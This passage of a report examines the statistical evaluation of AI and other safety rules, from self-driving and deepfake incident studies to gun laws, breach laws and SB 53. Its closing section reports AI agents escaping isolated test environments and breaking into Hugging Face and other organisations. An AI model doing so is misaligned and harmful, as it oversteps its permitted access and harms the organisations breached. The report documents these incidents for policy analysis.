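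Two of the regulatory actions were federal policy statements on automated vehicles. After the first, in September 2016, the average fell by 1.17 standard deviations, and after the second, in September 2017, it rose by 1.97. Regression toward the mean could explain the fall, because the first statement came four months after a fatal Tesla crash, and incidents had risen after that crash. The six months after the second statement include the March 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. They also include an incident involving the navigation app Waze during a wildfire, which a policy on automated vehicles could hardly have prevented.

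These changes are hard to convert into numbers of incidents. If the tests used the monthly incident counts, a standard deviation is about 0.87 incidents, so the changes are about one fewer incident a month and 1.7 more. But the appendices seem to mix two versions of the series, one dated by when incidents happened and the other by when the press reported them. Self-driving incidents increase over time in one place, with a rate ratio of 1.44 for every 37 months, but decrease in another, with a ratio of 0.36.

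The tests also had very little power. At the average rate, six months contain about 3.5 incidents. Under the exact test described earlier, a fall to zero is significant only if at least five incidents came before it. The six months before a rule have only a 28% chance of containing that many, so even a rule that eliminated every incident would usually not produce a significant result. The correction for 17 tests makes the requirement stricter. The lack of significant results is therefore almost no evidence about whether the rules worked.

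Abraham and colleagues nevertheless consider the result informative. They argue that companies react to fatal crashes so quickly that the six months afterwards include both the shock and the response. Uber, for example, suspended testing within nine days of the Tempe crash. In monthly data, the crash and the suspension have the same date, so they appear as a single fall of 0.68 standard deviations.

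That may well describe what happened at Uber, but the other results don't require such an explanation. Abraham and colleagues expected eight of the events to reduce incidents and nine to increase them. Incidents moved in the expected direction after six events, moved in the opposite direction after eight and barely changed after three. Coin tosses would have correctly predicted the direction of about seven of the 14 changes. Their best forecasting model also gives the latest month's count a weight of only about 5%, roughly what you would expect if incidents occurred at a steady rate and varied by chance.

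### Cruise and the two collision records

California's mandatory collision reports can be used to check the media-based record. The two series correlate only weakly (0.12), as mentioned earlier. Abraham and colleagues also tried shifting one series by up to six months in case the press was slow to report. The highest correlation was 0.20, at two months, and was still not statistically significant. They count 85 months of overlap, although the dates they give span only 74. If there were 85 independent months, the 95% interval for the unshifted correlation would run from about −0.09 to 0.33, so a strong relationship is unlikely.

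They also sorted each month into one of six phases, from no recorded incidents to a persistently high level, based on the number of incidents and the recent trend. The two records agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. That gives a kappa of 0.062, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The records could not match in 54% of the months, because the media-based record had no incidents in those months and California's had at least one collision in every month. In the remaining 39 months, they agreed about a third of the time. The correlation is better evidence that the records diverge because it doesn't depend on how the phases are defined.

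After a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian and dragged them about 20 feet in October 2023, the company suspended operations. Its collision reports in California fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. If seven collisions a month were still expected, the chance of having none in a given month would be exp(−7), or about 0.1%. But in the media-based record, self-driving incidents rose by 0.37 standard deviations in the six months after the suspension, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a spike in press coverage. An evaluator using only that record might have concluded that the suspension had no effect.

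The clearest effect in the study is the fall in Cruise's collisions, which happened because the suspension reduced the company's driving to almost zero. The result therefore doesn't show whether a rule would make cars safer per mile while they keep driving. The total harm also depends on how Cruise's former passengers travelled instead.

The main text dates the Cruise dragging incident to October 2023, but an appendix dates it to January 2023. With only three or four incidents on each side of an event, moving one by nine months can considerably change the before-and-after comparison.

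### Twenty-two events for deepfakes

Abraham and colleagues studied 296 deepfake incidents between March 2017 and September 2025. They estimated exposure from the number of users who had starred eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site for sharing software, because deepfakes have no equivalent of miles driven. They halved the weight of old stars every two years. They then used a regression to predict monthly incidents from this measure, Google searches for "deepfake", and a curved time trend. Their outcome, "excess risk", is the logarithm of the ratio of observed to predicted incidents.

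They compared the average excess risk in the three months before and after each of 22 events, and corrected for multiple tests as before. They list six of the results individually:

| Event | Month | Average before | Average after | Change | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas law on election deepfakes | September 2019 | −0.54 | −1.08 | −0.54 | 0.305 |
| Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge | December 2019 | −1.42 | +0.35 | +1.77 | 0.006 |
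| California deepfake law takes effect | January 2020 | −1.08 | +0.01 | +1.09 | 0.146 |
| TikTok policy update | August 2020 | +0.05 | −1.73 | −1.78 | 0.002 |
| Bletchley Declaration on AI safety | November 2023 | −0.41 | +0.03 | +0.44 | 0.288 |
| EU AI Act enters into force | August 2024 | −0.43 | −0.14 | +0.29 | 0.068 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that TikTok's policy reduced risk, while broad laws and declarations failed because they couldn't reach the anonymous people making deepfakes. The theory is plausible because a platform can remove a video directly, but the tests provide little support for it.

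The TikTok result depends on very few incidents. The database recorded only 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month around that time, so each three-month window probably contained one incident or none. A p-value of 0.002 is surprising with so little data. There are 20 ways to choose three months out of six, so even if the three months with the fewest incidents all came after the policy, that would happen by chance one time in 20, a p-value of 0.05. Counting equally extreme rises as well doubles the p-value to 0.10.

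The t-test can produce a much smaller p-value because it assumes that the monthly values follow a bell curve. Months without incidents probably all had similar scores, which would have made the variation look tiny and the difference look very reliable. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so Abraham and colleagues presumably replaced zeros with a small number, and the size of the fall depends on the number they chose.

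The timing is also a problem, because a search of the series for abrupt shifts, with no dates specified, found a fall starting in July 2020, the month before TikTok's policy. The paper labels the following 15 months a period of "COVID-era suppression", which suggests another cause. The raw count of incidents did not fall. The database recorded 0.3 a month from July 2020 to February 2022, compared with 0.2 in the preceding 40 months. Excess risk fell because the model predicted more incidents than were recorded.

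Another platform's policy, Facebook's ban on deepfakes, seems to contradict the theory. The ban began in January 2020, the same month as California's law, so monthly data can't separate their effects. A test of the ban should therefore give the same result as the test of the law, a rise of 1.09.

The test of the EU AI Act used August 2024, when the Act entered into force but imposed no duties on deepfakes. The Act's first prohibitions took effect in February 2025, which Abraham and colleagues list as a separate event. As adopted, the Act scheduled its duty to disclose deepfakes for August 2026. An evaluator might look for companies preparing early, but the lack of a fall in the three months after August 2024 doesn't show that the duties failed.

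Even if the duties had applied, the test could have detected only a large effect. By then the database was recording about 6.7 deepfake incidents a month, or about 20 in each window. At those counts, the 95% interval for the rate ratio runs from the estimate divided by 1.9 to the estimate multiplied by 1.9, and overdispersion would widen it.

### Waves of rules that seemed to make deepfakes worse

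Abraham and colleagues also grouped the events into four waves and compared excess risk in the six months before and after each wave. Excess risk rose by 1.00 standard deviations after a wave of early laws and platform bans in January 2020, and by 1.12 after a wave of technical standards and EU proposals that they date to January 2022. Both increases were statistically significant (corrected p = 0.007 for each). The changes after the later waves, in October 2023 and March 2024, were small and not significant.

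They attribute the increases in deepfakes after the early rules to an upward trend that had already begun, rather than to the rules. That is reasonable, especially for the second wave. They searched for abrupt shifts and found a lasting rise starting in March 2022, two months after that wave. But if a trend can make a harmless rule look harmful, the same comparison can't establish that other rules had no benefit. An interrupted time series would have projected the trend from before each rule. The regression removes only a smooth curve fitted to the whole record. That curve can miss sudden surges, and because it is also fitted to the months after each rule, it may absorb part of a lasting effect.

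The tests also treat neighbouring months as independent, although Abraham and colleagues knew that nearby months resemble each other, since they chose the three-month window based on how quickly the autocorrelation fades. If the correlation between one month and the next were 0.5 and halved with each further month, a three-month average would be about as informative as 1.6 independent months.

The events also overlap. The average after the Texas law and the average before the California law are both −1.08, apparently because they cover the same three months. A low figure for those months makes the Texas law look better and the California law look worse. Three international or national measures, including the Bletchley Declaration, date from 30 October to 1 November 2023, so monthly data could not separate their effects.

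Abraham and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits. They describe the tests as "descriptive evidence" and warn that other events may have happened in the same months. They note that journalists probably missed many early deepfakes, and that the method gives an academic demonstration the same weight as a multi-million-dollar fraud. But elsewhere they write that TikTok's intervention "did work", a much stronger claim than is justified given these caveats.

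They have much better evidence that recorded deepfake incidents rose sharply and did not return to the old level. The average rose from 0.3 a month before March 2022 to 6.5 afterwards, and the shift remained when they changed the exposure measure and other settings. It is less clear whether deepfake tools became more dangerous per use. From February to September 2025, the database recorded 13.2 incidents a month, the most of any period, but excess risk was close to its long-run average because the exposure measure, GitHub stars, had also grown. Stars are a crude measure of how often people use a tool, so that comparison could easily be wrong.

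### Did Tesla's Autopilot recall work?

A recall is narrower than a law, but it requires a company to fix a specific defect, so a regulator can investigate whether the fix worked. In December 2023, Tesla recalled its vehicles with Autopilot, a Level 2 driver assistance system, because the system's controls might not prevent drivers from misusing it. Regulators had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role. Tesla's software update made warnings larger, checked drivers' attention more strictly, and suspended drivers for a week if they repeatedly ignored the warnings.

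The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into the update on 25 April 2024, after finding 20 crashes in cars that already had it. The inquiry covers about 2.03 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). The agency's letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), divides the crashes into nine in which the car hit something in its path, six in which it lost control on a slippery road, and five in which the driver had accidentally turned off automatic steering while cruise control stayed on.

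These crashes show that the update did not eliminate the problem, but they don't show whether the update reduced it, because nobody knows how many crashes would have happened otherwise. The count may also be incomplete, because most of the crashes were identified from reports filed under the Standing General Order. Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026) describes a separate inquiry, opened in August 2025, into crash reports that Tesla had filed several or more months late.

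The agency also tested the update directly and, with the driver-monitoring camera covered, its engineers could not identify a difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. This test required no crashes and no estimate of what would have happened without the recall. It is strong evidence about the timing of warnings when the camera is covered, but it doesn't show how well they work when the camera can see the driver. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that the letter showed the recall had done little to solve Autopilot's problems. The engineering test supports his view better than the 20 crashes do.

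To estimate the recall's effect on crashes, NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven with and without Autopilot for each month from January 2021 to the recall, and for each week afterwards. For the weeks after the recall, it asked for separate Autopilot mileage for cars with and without the update. It also asked when each car received the update, how many warnings drivers saw, and whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes the new activation control and other changes would prevent. With these figures, evaluators could calculate crashes per mile and compare cars with and without the update in the same week.

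Even then, they would have to decide which changes count as part of the recall. One change, a simpler way to turn on Autopilot, was optional and reversible. Tesla later adjusted the sensitivity of another one. It also released separate updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in high-speed turn lanes. If wet-road crashes fell afterward, the recall might not have been the reason.

NHTSA listed the inquiry as open in 2024, and its current status is unclear. Closing it would not necessarily mean that the recall had worked. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reports that in April 2026 the agency closed another investigation into a feature that lets owners move parked cars by phone. Tesla had updated the software, and the known incidents were rare, happened at low speed and injured no one. But the agency said that closing the investigation did not mean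 it had ruled out a safety defect.

### Measuring behaviour instead of harm

A law may change what developers do long before anyone can measure its effect on harm. *Governance by Evidence* (Veskoukis and Kalles, 2025) looked for such a change in decision trees, models that reach a prediction through a series of questions about inputs such as a patient's age or diagnosis. Privacy laws regulate many of these inputs, so the study used an interrupted time series to test whether published papers reported fewer regulated inputs after such laws were adopted.

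The study began with 19,405 records of scholarly articles and found 596 papers whose abstracts named usable inputs. A language model matched the inputs to 13 privacy frameworks in the European Union and the United States. Judging from a human audit, only about 42% of the final matches were correct at every step. These errors would bias the rate ratios if the model labelled older and newer papers differently, but not if the share of correct matches stayed constant.

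Veskoukis and Kalles then fitted a Poisson model with the number of papers as the exposure. They found no clear immediate change in the number of regulated inputs per paper in a law's reference year, usually the year it was adopted (rate ratio 1.058, 95% interval 0.894 to 1.252). The number fell by 1.4% a year before the reference year and by 4.2% a year afterwards, but the change in slope was not statistically significant (p = 0.133).

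They calculate that the later trend implies a 19% fall over five years, but this compares the fifth year with the reference year, not with what would have happened without the law. The earlier trend would have produced a fall of about 7%. With the small initial rise included, the model's estimate for the fifth year is only about 8% below the projected earlier trend, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

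The measure itself might also create a downward trend. For each year and law, Veskoukis and Kalles count the distinct regulated inputs across all papers and divide by the number of papers. If age is the only regulated input used, the rate is 1 when there is one paper and 0.1 when there are ten. As researchers publish more papers, they are likely to repeat more inputs, so the rate can fall even if no researcher changes their behaviour. Including the number of papers as an offset does not fix this, because the offset builds in the assumption that twice as many papers will contain twice as many distinct inputs.

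The interval for the immediate change is still far narrower than a handful of incidents could give. But it is based on what researchers wrote in abstracts, and companies may use different data in the systems they deploy. Privacy laws also allow many uses of regulated data under certain conditions, so a hospital could comply fully, protect its patients better and still use the same inputs as before.

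## Can places or companies outside the law serve as a comparison?

Abraham and colleagues often could not separate a rule's effect from an existing trend. Such a trend usually affects other places too, so evaluators can look at incidents over the same months in places the law did not cover. Campbell and Ross compared Connecticut with four neighbouring states in this way. If incidents fell just as much where the law did not apply, something else probably caused the fall.

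### Three designs and what they assume

Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group under the law. With counts, evaluators usually divide instead. Suppose incidents fall from 10 to 4 in a state with a law and from 10 to 8 in a state without one. The two ratios are 0.4 and 0.8, so the estimated rate ratio is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The comparison implies that the first state would have had 8 incidents without its law and that the law prevented 4.

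The comparison requires parallel trends, meaning that incidents in the two states would have changed equally if neither had passed a law. Their incident rates can differ. "Equally" can refer to the number of incidents or to the percentage, and the choice matters when the states differ in size. If the larger state went from 50 incidents to 40, an equal percentage fall would take the smaller state from 10 to 8, while an equal fall in number would take it from 10 to zero. The smaller state's 4 actual incidents would make the law look harmful if the expected number were zero. Percentages usually make more sense for counts, but a short record can't confirm that.

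A controlled interrupted time series fits a trend to each group's data from before the law, then measures how much further the group under the law departed from its trend than the comparison group did. The two groups can therefore have different trends. The evaluator has to assume that any other sudden change at the time, such as the release of a new generation of models, affected both groups equally.

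Synthetic control is useful when no single place resembles the one with the law. Researchers take a weighted average of several places, for example 60% of one state and 40% of another, and choose the weights so that the average tracks the state with the law in the years before the law. They assume that the same average would have kept tracking that state without the law. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, explain that researchers often have at least as many weights to estimate as time periods. The average then fits the past better than it predicts the future. This problem is worse when incidents are rare. If a state happened to have incidents in 2021 and 2023, the method will give more weight to other states that had incidents in the same years by chance.

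### What a comparison costs in precision

A comparison group has its own random variation, which adds to the uncertainty of the estimate. For the two states above, the variance of the logarithm of the rate ratio is

1/10 + 1/4 + 1/10 + 1/8 = 0.575

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.11 to 2.2, so the law may have prevented almost nine-tenths of incidents or more than doubled them. Without the comparison, the estimate would be 0.4, with an interval from 0.13 to 1.28. The comparison removes the effect of any shared trend, but it widens the interval from a factor of 3.2 on either side of the estimate to a factor of 4.4.

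A larger comparison group adds less uncertainty. If incidents outside the law fell from 1,000 to 800, the factor would return to 3.2. It could go no lower, because the uncertainty from having only 10 and 4 incidents under the law would remain.

Without a comparison state, detecting a halving of the incident rate with 80% power took 49 incidents before a law and 25 after it. With a comparison state of equal size and a constant rate, it takes about 82 before and 41 after in the state with the law, plus 82 in each period in the other state, which raises the total from 74 incidents to nearly 290. The comparison is probably still worthwhile when the background rate may have changed several-fold, as it did for deepfakes. When the rate is fairly stable and the counts are tiny, the comparison may add more error than it removes.

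### When only one place has the law

Standard tests can give far too many false alarms when few places adopt a law, even if hundreds of others do not. Alvarez and colleagues simulated one place with a law and 100 without, and drew every outcome from the same distribution, so the law had no effect. A commonly used test should have given a false alarm 5% of the time, but it gave one 84% of the time. With five places under the law, the rate was still 15%.

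The test estimates how much places with the law vary by measuring how far each is from their average. If only one place has the law, its result is the average, so the formula treats that result as unaffected by chance. Alvarez and colleagues advise against reporting the usual standard errors in this situation.

Conley and Taber proposed an alternative in 2011, which uses the other places to measure luck:

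1. Calculate the change in each place from before the law to after it.
2. Subtract the average change in the places without the law.
3. Find the share of places without the law whose result is at least as far from zero as that of the place with it. This share is the p-value.

Each place contributes only one number, so correlation between neighbouring months no longer matters. But the method assumes that the place with the law is normally about as variable as the others, and it requires many other places for comparison.

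A closely related permutation test can be used with fewer places. It calculates how often the place with the law would have the most extreme result if all the places were interchangeable. With one state under a law and five without one, that happens one time in six, so the p-value can't fall below about 17%, even if the law eliminated every incident. Reaching the 5% level takes about twenty comparison places.

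Ferman and Pinto (2019) showed that Conley and Taber's method finds too many effects when the state with the law is small and too few when it is large, because rates vary more in small populations. The method would therefore tend to miss real effects of a law in California, the most populous state. Ferman and Pinto correct for this by estimating how variation depends on population, which again requires many comparison states.

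If several places adopt similar laws, evaluators can test whether the places consistently do better or worse than the comparison group. The test assumes that if the laws have no effect, each place is as likely to do better as worse, which is doubtful for very small counts. Under that assumption, six places would all differ from the comparison group in the same direction only 2 times in 64, or about 3% of the time. Five places would do so about 6% of the time, so the test needs at least six places to reach the 5% level.

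Adding more places to the comparison doesn't help much if each has hardly any incidents. Suppose twenty similar states average 1.5 incidents each both before and after one of them passes a law, and that state goes from three incidents to none. By luck alone, about 7% of states would see a fall of three or more, so the chance that at least one of the other 19 sees such a fall is about 75%.

### Laws that change behaviour elsewhere

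All these designs assume that the law does not affect the comparison group. This assumption will often be false for AI laws, because developers tend to offer the same model in many places. If a California law leads a developer to add a safeguard to its model, users in Texas will probably get the safeguard too. If incidents then halve in both states, the estimated rate ratio is 1, and the law appears to have had no effect.

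Partial spillover causes a smaller error than full spillover. If the law cuts incidents by 50% in California and by 40% elsewhere, the estimated rate ratio is 0.5/0.6 = 0.83. The law then appears to have prevented a sixth of California's incidents instead of half, and the estimate also leaves out every incident the law prevented outside the state.

Spillover can also make a law look more effective than it is. A developer might withhold a risky product from the state with the law and promote it more heavily elsewhere. If incidents fell from 10 to 5 in that state and rose from 10 to 15 in the comparison state, the estimate would be 0.33, even though the total stayed at 20.

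Self-driving cars are easier to study because each collision has a location, and a state can limit how many cars drive on its roads. But a company that fixes a fault after a crash in California will usually update its cars in Arizona too. The location of an incident involving an AI agent may be unclear, since the developer, the user and the victim can all be in different countries.

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by comparing outcomes within one place. *Mass homicide by firearm in Canada* tested a series of gun laws by comparing mass homicides committed with firearms to those committed by other methods. It found no distinguishable change after most of the laws, and a rise in firearm killings relative to the others after new rules in the 1980s. An evaluator of an AI law could similarly compare incidents involving the models it covers with those involving other kinds of AI in the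 same database. A general increase in press coverage would probably affect both groups. The comparison fails if people switch from covered models to others, as killers might switch from guns to other weapons.

### Thresholds and staggered laws

Laws on frontier AI usually apply only to developers above a threshold of computing power or revenue, so researchers could compare companies on either side of it, a method called regression discontinuity. It works well when many cases fall close to the threshold and nobody can choose which side they are on. For example, if a school offers extra lessons to everyone who scores below 50 on a test, pupils who scored 49 and 51 are probably very similar.

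Few AI developers are close to any threshold, and those above one tend to have more users, larger safety teams and more attention from journalists than those below it. A company could also keep its next model just under the threshold to avoid the law. Smaller companies often build products on larger companies' models, so a safeguard in a covered model may prevent incidents at companies that the law exempts.

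*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) proposes using regulatory thresholds to estimate how automation affects the chance that an AI failure causes harm. For example, a rule might require human review of transactions above a certain value. That could work for a bank with thousands of loan applications just above and below the threshold, provided that applicants don't adjust the amounts they ask for. The paper also suggests using the EU AI Act's tiers of oversight, but those tiers mostly sort AI systems by use, such as credit scoring or law enforcement, so there is no scale on which a system could be just below a threshold.

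Another proposal is to use difference-in-differences for rules that jurisdictions adopt at different times. In principle, this helps because each new law adds a place to study. But if developers change their models worldwide after the first law, later laws will change little. An evaluator would then find small effects in the later places even if the first law had worked very well.

Srivastava and Sah give no estimates. They aim for more than 500 incidents, including at least 75 from systems with little automation, to have a 90% chance of detecting a threefold difference in risk. They would also need to know how many systems were in use. Most incident databases don't record how automated a system was when it failed.

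### Mass shootings in Australia

Australia's gun laws show how much a long period of observation after a reform can add to the evidence from a small count. In April 1996, a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. The federal and state governments responded with the National Firearms Agreement, which banned civilian ownership of semi-automatic rifles and pump-action shotguns and introduced registration and locked storage. According to the University of Sydney's *Gun laws stopped mass shootings in Australia* (2018), the reform led to the destruction of more than a million guns, perhaps a third of those in private hands.

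Chapman, Stewart, Alpers and Jones (2018) counted shootings in which at least five people died, not including the perpetrator. They found 13 in the 210 months up to the reform and none in the next 260. At the earlier rate, Australia would have had about 16 more. They calculated that a constant rate would produce a difference this large about once in 200,000 times. Free Range Stats' *Poisson point processes, mass shootings and clumping* (2019) reproduced that figure from their code. The exact test described earlier gives (210/470)^13, or about one in 35,000. Either figure is strong evidence that the rate changed, but neither is the probability that the law was not the cause.

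The strength of this evidence comes from the length of time without a mass shooting. The same test would have given 49% after one year, 5% after four and a half years, and 0.3% after ten.

Chapman and colleagues also checked whether their conclusion would hold if one more shooting occurred. It did, although the p-value rose to about 0.0002, according to Free Range Stats. The check proved useful in May 2018, two months after they published, when a man in Osmington, Western Australia, shot six members of his family and then himself.

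Samara McPhedran, an Australian researcher, had objected that the quiet years might be a return to normal after an unusual cluster. Four of the 13 shootings happened between June and December 1987. Chapman and colleagues tested whether the shootings were more clustered than a Poisson process would produce, and got a p-value of 0.095 after allowing for the number of windows they had searched. With only 13 events, this test could easily miss real clustering. But even if those four shootings had a single cause, there would still be ten separate causes before the reform and none after it, which would happen by chance about one time in 3,000.

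McPhedran's objection is stronger if the years before 1987 are the right guide to what would have happened later without the reform. There were only 2 mass shootings from 1979 to 1986. If the underlying rate never changed, the chance that both would fall in those 96 months, rather than in the 260 after the reform, is about 7%. An evaluator who chose that window after seeing the results would make the evidence look weak, but more years of data after the reform can't establish whether 1979–86 or 1987–96 was the unusual period.

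### New Zealand as a comparison

New Zealand resembles Australia in many ways, and it continued to allow many of the guns that Australia had banned. *Mass shootings in Australia and New Zealand* (McPhedran and Baker, 2011) found that New Zealand had also had no mass shootings since 1997. It concluded that the results did not support the idea that Australia's ban had prevented mass shootings.

New Zealand had too few shootings to support a strong conclusion. *Eleven Years of Mass Gun Killings in Australia and New Zealand, 1987-97* (Alpers, 1997) counted 15 in the two countries together. Eleven of the 13 Australian shootings fall in those years, which leaves about four for New Zealand. If a country has four events in 18 years, the chance of none in the next ten is about 17% at a constant rate.

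Even the figure of four is uncertain, because the definitions may differ. *Mass Gun Killings in Australia and New Zealand, 1987-2015* (Alpers, 2016) lists 17 shootings with 139 deaths, compared with 15 and 130 in the earlier list. The two added shootings account for nine deaths, so at least one would not meet the five-death threshold that Chapman and colleagues used.

In March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. Every-Palmer, Cunningham and colleagues (2020) describe New Zealand's gun laws at the time as comparatively lax in *The Christchurch mosque shooting, the media, and subsequent gun control reform*. The attack ended the period without mass shootings that McPhedran and Baker had relied on. One of New Zealand's four earlier shootings was in February 1997, also after the Australian reform. On these rough figures, from 1987 to 2019 Australia had 11 shootings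 before the reform and 1 after, while New Zealand had 3 before and 2 after. The rate ratio is 0.14, with an interval from below 0.01 to about 2. The comparison with New Zealand is therefore still compatible with a reform that prevented almost every mass shooting or one that prevented none.

### Later attacks on the Australian result

Other critics have questioned which shootings should count. According to *A critical Response to “How firearm legislation impacts firearm mortality”*, six of the 13 were sprees with two or three victims at a time, which the killers could have carried out with any gun. In five of the other seven, the gunmen used types of gun that the reform did not ban. That would leave two shootings that the ban might have prevented directly, and a fall from two before the ban to none after it would have a 20% probability of happening by chance.

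In *Australia's 1996 gun law reforms halted mass shootings for 22 years* (2018), Chapman and colleagues rejected similar arguments from the criminologist Gary Kleck, who claimed that a killer who moves around is not a mass shooter and that such killers could do as much harm with single-shot guns. The reform also changed licensing and storage, so it could have prevented shootings with guns that remained legal. The result depends, too, on whether one counts shootings or victims. Alpers found that 57% of victims in the two countries died in shootings that involved a military-style semi-automatic, and Port Arthur alone accounts for a quarter of the deaths.

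In December 2025, gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney. They had obtained their guns legally, according to The Straits Times' *Australia’s capital to join gun buyback in response to Bondi Beach attack* (2026). If Osmington and Bondi are the only shootings since 1996 that meet the original definition, Australia had 13 in the 17.5 years before the reform and 2 in the 30 years after it. The rate after the reform was about 0.09 times the rate before it, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.4.

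It is less clear how the reform could have caused this. Australians now own more than four million guns, more than before Port Arthur, according to The Business Times' *Australia to buy back guns, toughen laws after Bondi massacre* (2026). A lasting effect would therefore have to come from the types of guns people own or who can get them, not the total number.

Studies of more common deaths are more precise but disagree. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* describes a comparison of Australia with a weighted average of 28 countries. Homicides fell significantly after the buyback, but suicides did not. Road deaths did not change, which is reassuring because a gun law shouldn't affect them. But a study by McPhedran, Baker and Singh compared Australia with Canada and New Zealand and found that firearm homicide fell most in New Zealand. Its lead author was affiliated with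 a shooting and hunting organisation.

Ramchand and Saunders (2021) reviewed this research in *What Happens When Guns Are Taken Away*. They judged the strongest evidence to be consistent with the reform having reduced mass shootings, firearm suicides and killings of women, although deaths were already falling before 1996. That seems fair. The long period since the reform makes chance an unlikely explanation for the fall in mass shootings, but the case that the reform caused it still depends largely on how plausible the mechanism is.

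Australia's parliament passed another gun law in January 2026, including a new buyback. Its effect on mass shootings will be much harder to evaluate. Since 1996 there has been about one mass shooting every 15 years, so an evaluator would need about 45 years without one to conclude, at the 5% level, that the rate had fallen.

### Data-breach disclosure laws

US data-breach laws are a closer parallel to transparency duties for AI developers. They require companies to tell people when their personal data is stolen. Having to announce breaches gives companies a reason to invest in preventing them, and people who are warned can protect their accounts. California's law took effect in 2003, and most other states followed over the next few years.

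*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used these staggered dates in a difference-in-differences study, comparing changes in reported identity theft in states that had adopted a law with changes in states that had not yet done so. It estimated that the laws reduced reported identity theft by about 6%. An effect that small is detectable only when the harm is very common. To detect it, even a simple before-and-after comparison would need more than 4,000 incidents in the first period and almost as many in the second. Americans file hundreds of thousands of identity theft complaints a year.

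The main doubt is that the data include only the identity thefts that victims report. A breach notice may lead people to check their bank statements and discover thefts they would otherwise have missed, so the real effect could be larger than the estimate. It could also be smaller, if people who had received many notices stopped reporting thefts.

Spillover is a problem here too. A national retailer that improves its security because of California's law also protects customers in states without one, so comparing states makes the laws look less effective than they are. Kesari's study of encryption loopholes has the same problem.

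Like breach notification laws, AI transparency duties require disclosure rather than a particular safeguard, and a few states have acted before the federal government. But a breach notice goes to the people at risk, while an incident report under California's SB 53 goes to a state office and stays largely confidential, so the public has less chance to protect itself or pressure the company. Evaluators of the breach laws also had dozens of adopting states and a record of complaints that began before most of the laws did. There is no comparable record for the catastrophic harms that SB 53 aims to prevent.

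## What does the record so far show about frontier AI requirements?

SB 53 is one of several new laws that give developers of the most capable general-purpose models duties such as publishing safety frameworks and reporting incidents. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has its own rules for these models. In SB 53's first eleven months in force, through November 2026, several developers disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. A critic could easily cite those break-ins as proof that the law had failed.

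### Four sets of rules

SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), all such developers must publish transparency reports, tell the state about critical safety incidents and set up a channel for whistleblowers. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. These larger developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if they fail to report an incident or make false statements about their compliance.

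New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's law closely. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions in the three laws as nearly identical, although Illinois also requires independent audits of large developers. The EU's AI Act has a lower computing threshold and a broader definition of a reportable incident.

| Law | Developers covered | Incidents they must report | Start date | Record by the end of November 2026 |
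|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Those using more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Death or injury after a loss of control or unauthorised access to a model; catastrophic harm; some deception by a model | 1 January 2026 | 11 months |
| New York, RAISE Act | Nearly the same as California | Nearly the same as California | 1 January 2027 | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Nearly the same as California | Nearly the same as California | Enacted in mid-2026 | At most about 6 months |
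| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Usually those using more than 10^25 operations | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental-rights law | 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission from 2 August 2026 | 16 months, 4 of them with enforcement |

The date for Illinois comes from KPMG (2026). New York legislators postponed enforcement until January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the delay will give developers more time to prepare.

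Reporting deadlines differ more than the definitions do. SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, gives developers 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will give them 72 hours. The EU requires reports "without undue delay".

A New York incident report must contain the same four items as a California one. IRMI lists them as the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. This should make it easy to combine the two states' records. But many incidents will probably appear in both, so an evaluator who added the totals would count those incidents twice.

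The laws also overlap in time. The EU's duties began five months before SB 53 and apply to many of the same companies, so the months just before SB 53 do not show how developers behave without regulation. New York's law will be harder to evaluate because it will take effect after a year of nearly identical duties in California. A before-and-after comparison could at best estimate what New York's law adds to California's.

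### Incidents involving developers' own agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment that should have been isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. OpenAI announced this on 21 July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also found that their systems had hacked into places they shouldn't have.

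Anthropic made its first disclosure on 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In early September, Reuters reported a fourth case at Anthropic. Later that month, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

| Made public | Developer | What happened | Reportable under SB 53? |
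|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2026 | OpenAI | Agents under test broke into Hugging Face in July | No, according to the state |
| 30 July 2026 | Anthropic | Models broke into three organisations during misconfigured tests that dated back to April | Apparently not |
| Early September 2026 | Anthropic | A fourth break-in | Apparently not |
| Late September 2026 | OpenAI | Agents probed US government websites during the summer | Apparently not |
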